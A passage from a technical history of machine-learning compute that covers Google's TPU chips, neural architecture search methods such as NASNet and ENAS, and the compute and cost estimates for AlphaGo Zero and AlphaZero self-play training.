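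Reading a number from a large memory takes much more energy than multiplying it, so the array saves energy by reusing each input it reads. Here, the chip reads each input once and uses it twice. The full-size array uses each input 256 times, so 256 reads supply 65,536 multiply-adds. Half of the slots in the table are idle because two examples are too few to fill the array. With a long stream of examples, all cells work on nearly every tick.

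### How much faster the first TPU was

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six networks that represented 95% of this kind of work in Google's data centres. They compared it with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and with one of the two chips on a K80:

| Comparison | Average of the six networks | Weighted by Google's use |
|---|---|---|
| K80 chip against CPU | 1.1× | 1.9× |
| TPU against CPU | 14.5× | 29.2× |
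| TPU against K80 chip | 13.2× | 15.3× |

The TPU ranged from as fast as the K80 chip on one network to 60 times as fast on another. Four of the six networks ran well below the TPU's rated speed because its memory could supply only 34 GB of weights per second.

The K80 did poorly partly because users were waiting for answers. One network had to respond within 7 milliseconds, which limited the GPU to batches of 16 instead of 64 and left it at 37% of its top speed. The TPU could process batches of 200 within the same limit and reached 80% of its top speed. Training has no such time limit, so these speedups do not show how GPUs compare with specialized chips for training.

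The K80 was an old design by the time Google published the results, and Nvidia's newer P40 could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues said they had compared hardware available in early 2015, when the P40 was not yet available. They also estimated that giving the TPU the K80's type of memory would make it two to three times as fast.

The objection still mattered to anyone choosing a chip in 2017. The K80 was rated at 2.8 TFLOP/s at the clock rate Google used, and the P40's rating was 17 times as high. If the P40 reached the same share of its rated speed as the K80, it would roughly match the TPU, although limited memory bandwidth might prevent this. It would also need more power, with a limit of 250 watts compared with the TPU's 75.

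The CPU results have a similar weakness, because the CPU used floating-point arithmetic. One network ran about 3.5 times as fast on the CPU when the team rewrote it to use 8-bit arithmetic. If the other networks gained as much, the TPU's performance per watt would be 12 to 24 times the CPU's, rather than 41 to 83 times.

### The second TPU

The second TPU, which Google announced in May 2017, could train networks as well as run them. It multiplies numbers in bfloat16 and adds up the products in single precision. Google's software already used bfloat16 to save space. Jouppi recalled in a 2025 talk that the software kept the first 16 bits of each 32-bit number, which preserves the full exponent. The format also makes multipliers smaller. Dean explains that a grid of adders takes up much of a multiplier's area, and the number of adders grows with the square of the fraction's length. Single precision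 needs 576 adders, half precision 121 and bfloat16 64.

Each chip in Google's second TPU has two systolic arrays of 128 × 128 cells and 16 GB of stacked memory with a bandwidth of 700 GB per second, about 20 times that of the first TPU. Chips take so long to design that researchers' needs can change in the meantime. Batch normalisation became popular in 2015, when Google was already working on the second TPU, so the engineers had to add circuits for it.

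The other main change was a dedicated network. Four links connect each chip to its neighbours in a 16 × 16 grid, and the links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side. Each link carries 62 GB per second in each direction. Google called the group of 256 chips a pod. The chips exchange gradients directly by all-reduce, without going through parameter servers or the CPUs.

Google announced a speed of 180 TFLOP/s for each "device", a board with four chips, and 11.5 PFLOP/s for a pod of 64 devices. Each chip contributed about 45 TFLOP/s, while the tensor cores on a single V100 were rated at 125 TFLOP/s. The pod's advantage was therefore its network, which joined 256 chips, compared with the eight GPUs in a DGX-1.

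Google's main example was a translation model that had taken a full day to train on 32 of the best GPUs on sale. It trained in an afternoon on an eighth of a TPU pod, which is also 32 chips. If the afternoon lasted six hours, each TPU chip was about four times as fast as each GPU. Google did not name the GPU, but a P100 would fit, since its single-precision speed is about a quarter of a TPU chip's rated speed.

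Later TPUs kept the same basic design. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ironwood, the 2025 version, is 50 times as fast per chip as TPU v2 in bfloat16 and has pods of 9,216 chips. Pod speed in bfloat16 increased about 1,800-fold. The paper's headline figure is 3,600-fold because it compares Ironwood's 8-bit arithmetic with the TPU v2 pod's 16-bit arithmetic.

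### Start-ups

Several start-ups also designed chips for neural networks. Nervana Systems, founded in 2014, ran its cloud service on Titan X GPUs while it developed its own chip. Intel bought the company in August 2016 for an estimated $408 million, and ended work on Nervana's chips in 2020 in favour of those from another start-up, Habana. Dean also mentions Cerebras and Graphcore. Investors put $1.5 billion into 45 chip start-ups over 18 months, which the 2026 paper on Google's TPUs attributes to the first TPU's influence, though Nervana was founded two years before Google revealed that chip. None of the training runs that OpenAI worked through in detail used a start-up's chip.

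### How much of the growth up to 2017 came from special chips

Most of the special hardware that OpenAI credited for part of the growth in 2016 and 2017 arrived late in the period:

| Hardware | Available |
|---|---|
| First TPU | 2015, inside Google, for running trained networks |
| P100 with NVLink | June 2016 in the DGX-1, early 2017 from other manufacturers |
| Second TPU | 2017 inside Google, February 2018 for outside users |
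| V100 | From the third quarter of 2017 |

The second TPU became available to outside users in 2018 through a public test version, described in insideHPC's *Google Cloud TPU Machine Learning Accelerators Now Beta* (2018). This version offered single devices, with whole pods to follow later that year.

The largest runs in OpenAI's worked examples used older GPUs. Xception and Google's translation system trained on K80s, and Neural Architecture Search ran on 800 K40s. These cards had no tensor cores, NVLink or fast half-precision arithmetic. The architecture search used about 4,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, although a K40 was only about three times as fast as a GTX 580. Chips built for neural networks therefore cannot explain most of the growth up to 2016, except possibly in Go, where Google used TPUs.

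Chips and links built for neural networks could have had a much larger effect in the second half of 2017. At 33% utilisation, a pod of second-generation TPUs would do about 3.8 petaflop/s-days of work in a day. It could do as much computation in about 16 hours as the published nine-day training run of Google's translation system.

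## 2016 to 2017: searching for network designs on hundreds of GPUs

In architecture search, a program proposes many network designs, trains and scores them, and uses the scores to propose better ones. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, trace the idea to the late 1980s or earlier. It attracted little attention until two Google researchers, Zoph and Le (2016), used 800 K40 GPUs for it in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. Each GPU trained a different network, so the GPUs hardly had to communicate, and the researchers could use all 800 without large batches, new chips or fast links.

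### How the controller designs a network

Zoph and Le used a second network, the controller, to write the designs. It is a small LSTM, the kind of network that Google also used for translation. In the image experiments, every candidate is a stack of convolutional layers, and the controller makes four kinds of choice for each layer:

1. The height of the filters, which can be 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels.
2. The width of the filters, with the same four options.
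3. The number of filters, which can be 24, 36, 48 or 64.
4. The earlier layers that feed their outputs into this one. Links that jump over layers are called skip connections.

For each choice, the controller computes a probability for every option and uses these probabilities to pick one at random. The pick becomes its input for the next choice, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. The first three choices allow 64 combinations per layer, or about 10²⁷ for a network of 15 layers, without counting the skip connections.

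The software then trains the design for 50 epochs on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10 and measures its accuracy on a validation set of 5,000 others. The reward is the cube of the highest validation accuracy from the last five epochs. Cubing widens the gaps between good designs, so an increase in accuracy from 90% to 92% raises the reward by 0.05 instead of 0.02.

Ordinary backpropagation cannot train the controller, because accuracy has no gradient with respect to a choice between 3 and 5 pixels. Zoph and Le used a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. After a batch of m designs, the controller's weights θ move a small step along

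(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) × (Rₖ − b)

Here aₜ is the t-th choice in design k, P is the probability the controller gave that choice, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Rₖ is the design's reward, and b is a baseline, a running average from earlier designs. A step along ∇ log P makes the choice more probable. The factor Rₖ − b scales that step and reverses it for designs that score below the baseline.

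Suppose the baseline is 0.73, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. A design with 92% accuracy has a reward of 0.78, so the update makes all its choices slightly more probable. A design with 85% accuracy has a reward of 0.61, and its choices become less probable. Every choice in a design gets the same credit, including the bad choices in a good design, so the controller needs many designs to learn which choices help.

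### Why the search could use 800 GPUs

With data parallelism, the GPUs exchange gradients after every batch, but the candidates in an architecture search train independently. Each GPU receives a design as a list of at most a few hundred numbers, trains it for a day or two, and returns one score. Every candidate also keeps its normal batch size, so adding GPUs does not cause the loss of accuracy that came with large batches.

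Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each of which sent out eight designs at a time for training. When all eight had finished, the copy computed a gradient and sent it to a parameter server, as in Google's DistBelief. The controller's two layers had only about 20,000 weights, so each gradient was roughly 80 KB.

Part of the work was still sequential, because the controller could learn only from networks that had finished training. With 12,800 candidates on 800 GPUs, each GPU trained 16 networks, one after another. The controller received 1,600 updates, and with 100 copies of it running at once, a typical gradient was about 99 updates out of date. On 12,800 GPUs, all the candidates could have trained at the same time, but the search would have been random, because the controller would have had to propose every candidate before it had any scores to learn from.

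### Results on CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank

Zoph and Le reported three searches for image-recognition networks, each with different options. The second also let the controller choose the stride, which is how far a filter moves between positions. The third added two pooling layers.

| Search | Layers | Weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and connections only | 15 | 4.2 million | 5.50% |
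| With strides | 20 | 2.5 million | 6.01% |
| With pooling layers | 39 | 7.1 million | 4.47% |
| Same design, with 40 filters added to each layer by hand | 39 | 37.4 million | 3.65% |

With some human help, the method roughly matched the best human designs. The best comparable human design, a version of a network called DenseNet, had an error of 3.74%, or nine more misclassified images out of 10,000 than the method's final network. Another DenseNet reached 3.46%. The search itself reached 4.47%, and the researchers achieved the rest of the improvement by adding filters. They had also tuned the learning rate and three other settings after the search.

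Zoph and Le also altered the 15-layer design to see which parts mattered. Removing all its skip connections raised the error from 5.50% to 7.97%. Connecting every layer to all earlier ones raised it only to 5.56%, so the exact pattern of connections made little difference.

The second task was to predict the next word in Penn Treebank, a small collection of text that researchers often use to test language models. The measure is perplexity. A perplexity of 60 means the network is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. For this task, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the small calculation that a network like an LSTM repeats for every word. It filled in a tree of steps, choosing at each one whether to add or multiply two inputs and which function to apply to the result. Zoph and Le had the controller try 15,000 of the about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells.

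The best network had a perplexity of 62.4, compared with a previous best of 66.0, but it had 54 million weights and the earlier network had only 24 million. With 25 million weights, the new cell scored 64.0, so the improvement at similar size was about 2 instead of 3.6. The cell also worked on a task the controller had not designed it for, raising the BLEU score of Google's translation system by 0.5 without further tuning.

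### How much compute the search used

OpenAI estimated the compute for the image search in two ways. By counting operations:

50 epochs × 50,000 images × 10 billion multiply-adds × 12,800 networks × 2 × 3 ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP = 22 petaflop/s-days

By chip time:

800 GPUs × 4.2 TFLOP/s × 28 days × 0.33 ≈ 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP = 31 petaflop/s-days

Sources differ on whether the search took 28 days. Zoph and Le's description of the experiment gives the number of GPUs but not how long they ran. White and colleagues wrote that the search took two weeks, which would halve the second estimate to about 16. But Zoph and Le co-wrote two papers that give longer figures. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives 28 days, and *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) gives 21 to 28. Three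 to four weeks is therefore the better-supported figure.

The 2017 paper also gives the product of 800 GPUs and 28 days as 22,400 GPU-hours, but the unit should be GPU-days. The figure for its own search has the same error. *SNAS* (2018), a paper on a later search method, lists that search at 1,800 GPU-days.

OpenAI's assumption of 10 billion multiply-adds per image may be too high. In a network without strides or pooling, each weight is used in at most one multiply-add for each of the 32 × 32 positions in a CIFAR-10 image. The 15-layer design has 4.2 million weights, so it needs at most 4.3 billion multiply-adds per image, less than half of OpenAI's figure. If this design was typical, the search used about 10 petaflop/s-days, and the GPUs ran at about a tenth of their rated speed over the 28 days.

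Neither of OpenAI's estimates includes the search on Penn Treebank. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) lists that search at about 10,000 CPU-days.

### NASNet: searching for a cell

Searching directly on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 would have taken over 2,000 times as much compute per candidate for the same number of epochs. An image of 331 × 331 pixels has about 100 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and ImageNet has 24 times as many training images.

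Zoph and colleagues avoided this by searching for the design of a small group of layers, called a cell, and building the network from copies of it. The copies share a design but have different weights. Because the cell's design does not depend on image size or network depth, they could search on CIFAR-10, then stack more copies for ImageNet and train them from scratch.

The controller designed two cells, one that keeps the height and width of its input and one that halves them. Each cell consists of five blocks, and the controller made five choices for each block: two inputs, an operation for each input, and whether to add or concatenate the results. The 13 possible operations came from successful human designs and included several kinds of convolution and pooling.

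The search trained 20,000 candidates for 20 epochs each and took four days on 500 P100s (450, according to the paper's appendix). Whenever a GPU finished a network, it took the next design from a shared queue, so fast GPUs did not wait for slow ones. The group then trained the best 250 candidates fully. At 33% utilisation, 500 P100s would do about 7 petaflop/s-days of work in four days, less than a quarter of OpenAI's chip-time estimate for the first search.

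The resulting network, NASNet, had an average error of 2.40% on CIFAR-10, compared with the previous record of 2.56%. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 82.7%, which was 1.2 percentage points above the best published result. An unpublished human design called SENet had the same accuracy but needed 42.3 billion multiply-adds per image, while NASNet needed 23.8 billion. A small NASNet for mobile phones reached 74.0%, about three points more than human designs that needed a similar amount of arithmetic.

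### Evolution on 250 workers

Another Google group searched without a controller. For *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) kept a population of 1,000 networks on a shared file system. Each of 250 computers, called workers, repeated four steps:

1. Pick two networks at random and compare their accuracy on the validation set.
2. Delete the worse one.
3. Copy the better one and change the copy at random, for example by adding a convolution, changing a filter's size or altering the learning rate.
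4. Train the copy and add it to the population.

The workers never communicated directly. If two of them tried to change the same network, one gave up and picked another pair. *An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (Kyriakides and Margaritis, 2020) calls evolutionary search almost "embarrassingly parallel", a term for work that splits easily into independent parts. Reinforcement learning is harder to divide because its workers have to update a shared controller.

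Real and colleagues started from networks with a single layer and no convolutions, so that good results could not come from a human starting design. Their best network had 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the average over five experiments was 94.1%. Human-designed networks had reached 96.7%. Without changes, the program reached 77.0% on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes.

Each CIFAR-10 experiment took a few days and about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1 petaflop/s-day. It needed less compute than the controller-based search partly because each copy kept its parent's weights wherever the layers still matched. When the group turned off this weight inheritance, accuracy fell to 92.2%.

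Choosing parents at random instead of by accuracy gave only 87.3%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of selection because the random version did only about 1/450 as much arithmetic. Both experiments ran for the same time on the same hardware, but the random version produced mostly tiny networks and spent its time setting them up.

### One result or 12,800

OpenAI meant to chart the compute used to train a single model, but its figure for Zoph and Le is the total for 12,800 models. The final network was larger than most candidates and probably trained for longer. Even at twenty times the compute of an average candidate, training it would have taken only 0.03 petaflop/s-days, which is within the range for 2012 to 2014. The gap is similar for NASNet, where a hundred epochs of ImageNet training would take about 0.2 petaflop/s-days, compared with about 7 for the search.

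Most other entries on the chart leave out comparable work. Chollet trained four networks on Google's JFT images to test Xception, but OpenAI counted only one. Simonyan and Zisserman trained networks with 11 to 19 layers to study depth, and OpenAI's VGG estimate also covers only one. These researchers compared designs and settings themselves, while Zoph and Le used a program. Counting the trials only when a program runs them makes architecture search look much larger than ordinary research. The same rule would treat the 168,160 models that Shallue and colleagues trained for their study of batch size as a single run.

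There is still a case for counting the whole search. It was a single automatic procedure in which later designs depended on the scores of earlier ones, so it could not have produced the final network without the earlier candidates. The compute it used is also easy to calculate, unlike the compute used in unreported trials. But the search discarded the candidates' weights, while in an ordinary training run every update builds on the last.

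The choice affects the last of OpenAI's four periods. If every entry covered only the final network, the only worked example above 10 petaflop/s-days would be the estimate for Google's production translation system, which depends on a guessed multiplier. Zoph and Le's experiment is good evidence that Google would use 10 to 30 petaflop/s-days on one research question in 2016, but it provides little evidence of how much compute a single network could use at the time.

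### ENAS: the same search on one GPU

Two years later, Pham and colleagues showed that most of this compute had been unnecessary. Their method, ENAS, builds one large network that contains every candidate as a part, instead of training each candidate from scratch. Candidates that use the same filter at the same position share its weights.

ENAS alternates between two phases. It first trains the shared weights for one pass through the data, using designs that the controller proposes. It then holds those weights fixed and trains the controller, usually for 2,000 steps. Scoring a design takes one forward pass on a batch of validation examples, whereas Zoph and Le's search needed a full training run.

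ENAS found a recurrent cell for Penn Treebank in about 10 hours and image cells in 11.5 hours, each on a single GTX 1080 Ti. That card is rated at about 11 TFLOP/s, so at 33% utilisation the image search took about 0.0018 petaflop/s-days. This is nearly the same as OpenAI's count for one of the 12,800 candidates in the original search.

ENAS's image cells had an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65% for a NASNet of similar size. Its recurrent cell reached a perplexity of 55.8 on Penn Treebank, far below the 62.4 of the 2016 cell, but better training methods explain much of the improvement. By then, a human-designed LSTM with the same number of weights had reached 57.3. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce the published ENAS result with the released code, and another group measured a perplexity of 58.6 for the cell.

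### The random-search objection

ENAS needed so little computation to find good designs that they may have been easy to find. Pham and colleagues had tested this by training one random recurrent cell, which had a perplexity of 81.2, and one random pair of image cells, which had an error of 6.77%. Li and Talwalkar considered this test too weak, because a real random search tries many designs and keeps the best.

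They used random search with early stopping, which trains random designs for one epoch, continues training the best quarter for four times as long, and repeats this up to 300 epochs. On Penn Treebank, the search tried more than 300 designs in two GPU-days, and the best had a perplexity of 56.4. A GPU-day is one GPU running for a day, whatever its speed. The table compares results on CIFAR-10.

| Search | GPU-days | Error |
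|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet, small version | 1,800 to 2,000 | 2.65% |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 2.85% |

Random search matched ENAS, which showed that ENAS's designs were not exceptional. But random search needed nearly 20 times as many GPU-days, so the result did not show that ENAS was useless.

Li and Talwalkar then combined random search with shared weights. In the first run, it found a cell with a perplexity of 55.5, better than any earlier search method on the task. A second run that differed only in its random numbers gave 56.5. Many papers reported a single run, so differences of this size between methods could easily be due to chance. None of 12 papers on new search methods from major conferences since 2018 provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

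In direct comparisons, the controller found better cells than random search did, first in Zoph and Le's test on Penn Treebank and then in Zoph and colleagues' search for NASNet's cells. In the NASNet comparison, the controller's best design was more than one percentage point more accurate than random search's best after 20 epochs. Zoph and colleagues acknowledged that random search had come closer than in 2016, and took this as a sign that they had chosen the set of possible designs well.

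White and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from later studies. If a search trains 300 random designs, the best will on average be in about the top 0.3%. That is good enough when people have already limited the options to designs that work, as with NASNet's cells, but random search does poorly when the set of designs is large and varied. The early successes therefore depended a good deal on people's choices about what to search, and a learned controller is easier to justify where people know less about what works.

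### Architecture search in 2025 and 2026

The computing time needed for a search continued to fall. In *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours*, Dong and Yang (2019) used gradient descent to choose the design as well as the weights, and reached an error of 2.82% on CIFAR-10. By 2022, according to White and colleagues, researchers seldom used reinforcement learning for architecture search, because evolution and other methods had beaten it in direct comparisons. Methods that train one large shared network, as ENAS does, had become among the most popular.

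Nvidia now uses architecture search to make trained language models run more efficiently. Its method, Puzzle, searches for smaller replacements for individual layers of a finished model. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes two models made this way. First, Puzzle trains each replacement to imitate the part of the model it would replace, and records its quality, speed and memory use. These small training jobs can run in parallel, as the training of candidate networks did in 2016. Then an optimisation program picks one version of every layer to get the highest total quality within limits on memory and speed. For a model with 80 layers and 10 versions of each, there would be 10⁸⁰ combinations, but Puzzle would need to score only 800 replacements.

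*Nemotron-H* (2025) used a related search to shrink a model from 56 billion parameters to 47 billion. The search created candidates by removing the least important layers and neurons in different proportions, kept the roughly 400 that fitted into 31.7 GiB of memory, and ranked them with a quick test on a million tokens.

Many recent models use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) applies the method to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. The search sets how many experts each layer keeps and which layers can use only a limited stretch of earlier text. In *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026), the search can also give each mixture-of-experts layer a different size. Other researchers use language models to propose new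 designs, as in *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026).

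## 2015 to 2017: self-play in Go and the largest runs of the period

Architecture search used 800 GPUs to train thousands of separate networks. DeepMind's Go programs used more hardware, mostly to produce training data for a single network. OpenAI called AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero the most visible public example of "massive algorithmic parallelism".

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has up to 362 options per turn, and a game typically lasts hundreds of moves (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *ELF OpenGo*). This creates too many possible sequences of moves for the kind of search that the program Deep Blue used to beat the world chess champion in 1997.

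### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, described a way to learn such games without human examples. It pairs a neural network, the apprentice, with a tree search, the expert. The apprentice picks a move in a single forward pass, while the expert tries out many sequences of moves first. Expert iteration repeats four steps:

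1. The apprentice plays against itself, which supplies a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records which moves it prefers.
3. The apprentice trains to predict the expert's preferences.
4. The expert uses the improved apprentice to decide which moves to examine first.

The loop works as long as the search plays better than the network that guides it, because the network then has a stronger player to imitate. Anthony and colleagues measured how much a network helps the search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Adding a trained network halved the speed of their search, but the search with the network won 97% of games against the one without. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%. Their final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion, in 59% of games when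 MoHex ran ten times as many simulations per move. They had no access to newer, stronger versions of MoHex.

DeepMind developed the same method independently. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Anthony and colleagues estimated that training it took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their Hex program.

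### How the search improves on the network

For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network outputs a probability p for every possible move and a value v, the expected result for the player to move, which ranges from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions that branches at every move. For each move it stores the network's probability P, the number of visits N and the average value Q of the positions the move has led to. A simulation has three steps:

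1. Start at the current position and keep following the move with the highest Q + U, until reaching a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Run the network on the new position and add it to the tree.
3. Pass the value v back along the path, updating N and Q for every move on it.

The term U encourages the search to try moves that the network likes or that have few visits:

U = k × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N)

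DeepMind did not publish the value of the constant k, but Tian and colleagues, who rebuilt the program at Facebook, got the best results with 1.5. Suppose k is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has P = 0.5, 60 visits and an average value of 0.1, so Q + U is 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.22. Move B has P = 0.1, 4 visits and an average value of 0.2, so Q + U is 0.2 + 0.30 = 0.50. The next simulation follows B, although the network assigned A five times the probability. If B continues to do well, it will receive a growing share of the visits.

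During training, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations per move. Each candidate move's share of the visits becomes its search probability π. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to π so that games reach varied positions. After that, it plays the most visited move.

Silver and colleagues also rated the finished program with and without search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the network scored 3,055 alone and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move.

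### The loss function

Each position from a finished game becomes a training example, together with its search probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training minimises

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second, a sum over all moves a, is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The third, with c = 0.0001, keeps the weights θ small to reduce overfitting.

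For example, if the search gave 75% of its visits to one move and 25% to another, while the network had given each a probability of 50%, the second term is 0.69. It would fall to 0.56 if the network matched the search. If the network predicted a value of 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.64.

Some machines play games while others update the network using examples from the latest 500,000 games, and a third group tests the updated network. After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the current best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces that network in self-play.

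### Why self-play can use thousands of chips

Self-play games do not depend on one another, so each machine can play its own with a copy of the network. It only needs to send back the finished games and occasionally fetch new weights. In Anthony and colleagues' Hex program, the result of a search took up less than 1 KB, so even slow connections were enough.

Producing an example also takes far more arithmetic than learning from it. One move requires about 1,600 forward passes and yields one example. A forward and backward pass on that example takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. In AlphaGo Zero's longest run, self-play produced about 5.8 billion positions, assuming games averaged 200 moves, and the updates used 6.3 billion examples. Self-play therefore took about 490 times as much arithmetic as the updates.

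DeepMind computed the updates on 64 GPUs, in batches of 2,048 positions. The batch-size limits that had held back data parallelism therefore affected only a tiny share of the work. Tian and colleagues found that training suffered when there were far fewer than ten new games per batch, so adding machines for the updates would not have helped them.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo Fan, the first version, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. It had separate move and value networks, and the move network learned first from human games and then from self-play. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, had larger networks. Its value network learned from games that AlphaGo had played using search, an early step towards expert iteration. AlphaGo Master used much the same method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It beat top professionals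 60–0 online in January 2017.

| Program | Training time | Self-play games | Chips during play | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | No figure | No figure | 176 GPUs | Elo 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Several months | No figure | 48 TPUs | Elo 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | No figure | No figure | 4 TPUs | Elo 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 3 days | 4.9 million | 4 TPUs | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
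| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 40 days | 29 million | 4 TPUs | Elo 5,185, beat Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero | 34 hours | 21 million | 4 TPUs | Beat 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

A block is a pair of convolutional layers whose output the network adds to the block's input. Much of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee came from this design. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same games, using blocks instead of plain convolutional layers added over 600 Elo points. Merging the move and value networks added about 600 more. The 40-day version led AlphaGo Lee by 1,446 points.

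AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports using 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to update the network. Google had built the first TPU only to run trained networks, but self-play consists of forward passes, so the chip could do nearly all the computation in AlphaZero's training.

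AlphaZero also dropped the 400-game tests, so each new version of the network started playing immediately. To test this change, Tian and colleagues trained small networks for 12 hours with each procedure, and the one trained without the tests won 100–0. DeepMind tested AlphaZero only against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, so the result does not show that AlphaZero's 34 hours of training could replace AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.

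### The compute of the 40-day run

DeepMind did not report how many TPUs played AlphaGo Zero's training games, so an estimate has to start from the operations. The larger network has 40 blocks, or 80 convolutional layers, each with 256 filters of 3 × 3 that read 256 channels. At the board's 361 points, one layer takes

361 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 ≈ 0.21 billion multiply-adds

Eighty layers take 17 billion multiply-adds, or 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. (Anthony and colleagues count 79 layers, which changes the result by about 1%.) The whole run then comes to

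29 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 simulations × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP ≈ 3,650 petaflop/s-days

The numbers of games and simulations come from DeepMind, but the 200 moves are an assumption. Early games between nearly random players could last up to 722 moves, while in later ones the program resigned when it was clearly losing. The estimate also assumes that every simulation needs a new run of the network, but a search can reach the same position by different routes and reuse the earlier result. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) deducted 20% for this in its estimate for Facebook's program.

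The other parts of the run used little compute. Testing 3,100 new versions in 400 games each added about 4%, and the updates added about 7.5 petaflop/s-days, or 0.2%.

OpenAI's figure of a 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet implies about 1,700 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, a little less than half of this estimate. OpenAI rounded the figure and published no calculation for AlphaGo Zero, so the exact reason for the gap is unknown. The gap is within OpenAI's margin of error, a factor of 2 to 3.

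AlphaZero's hardware is known, so it offers a partial check on this method. For 800 simulations per move and a 20-block network, the method gives 5.7 × 10²² FLOP for self-play. Even at full rated speed, 5,000 first-generation TPUs could do only 5.6 × 10²² operations in 34 hours, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. Games may have been shorter than 200 moves, or many simulations may not have needed the network. If the TPUs ran at half their rated speed, the estimate is about double the true figure. The same correction would lower AlphaGo Zero's figure to about 1,800 petaflop/s-days, close to OpenAI's estimate.

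But the run may also have lasted longer. Wu puts AlphaZero's Go training at 41 TPU-years, or three days on 5,000 chips. If that is right, the original count would imply a plausible 48% utilisation, and the estimate for AlphaGo Zero would not need to be reduced. Even the lower figure of 1,700 is about 55 times OpenAI's higher estimate for architecture search.

Nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into generating training data through self-play. Updating the network took about 1,300 times as much compute as AlexNet, and including self-play raises the ratio to 300,000. AlexNet's total includes no compute for producing data, because people had taken and labelled the photographs. Counting self-play makes sense because the network could not have learned without those games, but the 300,000-fold increase partly reflects a change from collecting data to generating it by computer.

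### The 35-million-dollar estimate

*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post, put the price of repeating the experiments at about $35 million. It starts with the three-day run, in which each move took 0.4 seconds, and assumes 211 moves per game:

4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds ÷ 72 hours ≈ 1,595 machines

This run would cost $3.0 million at four TPUs per machine and $6.50 per TPU-hour. The 40-day run played 5.9 times as many games with a network twice as deep, so it would cost $35 million.

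The weakest assumption is that each self-play machine had four TPUs. DeepMind reported that number for AlphaGo Zero's matches against other programs, not for its training games. The same method gives about 29,000 TPUs for AlphaZero, nearly six times the 5,000 that DeepMind used. Correcting for this overcount lowers the cost estimate for the 40-day run to about $6 million, or $13 million if AlphaZero trained for the three days that Wu's figure implies.

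The post also used the price of a whole board as the price of one chip. The TPUs that Google rented out in March 2018 were boards with four second-generation chips. At 33% utilisation, 3,650 petaflop/s-days of work on these boards would have cost about $10 million.

These are the prices an outside customer would pay. According to the post, the rental price probably includes a sizable profit for Google, and the estimate leaves out researchers' salaries. The estimate also leaves out the preliminary run DeepMind used to tune the search. The $35 million figure is therefore probably several times too high for the computing alone, and it does not measure what DeepMind spent on the project.

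### ELF OpenGo and KataGo

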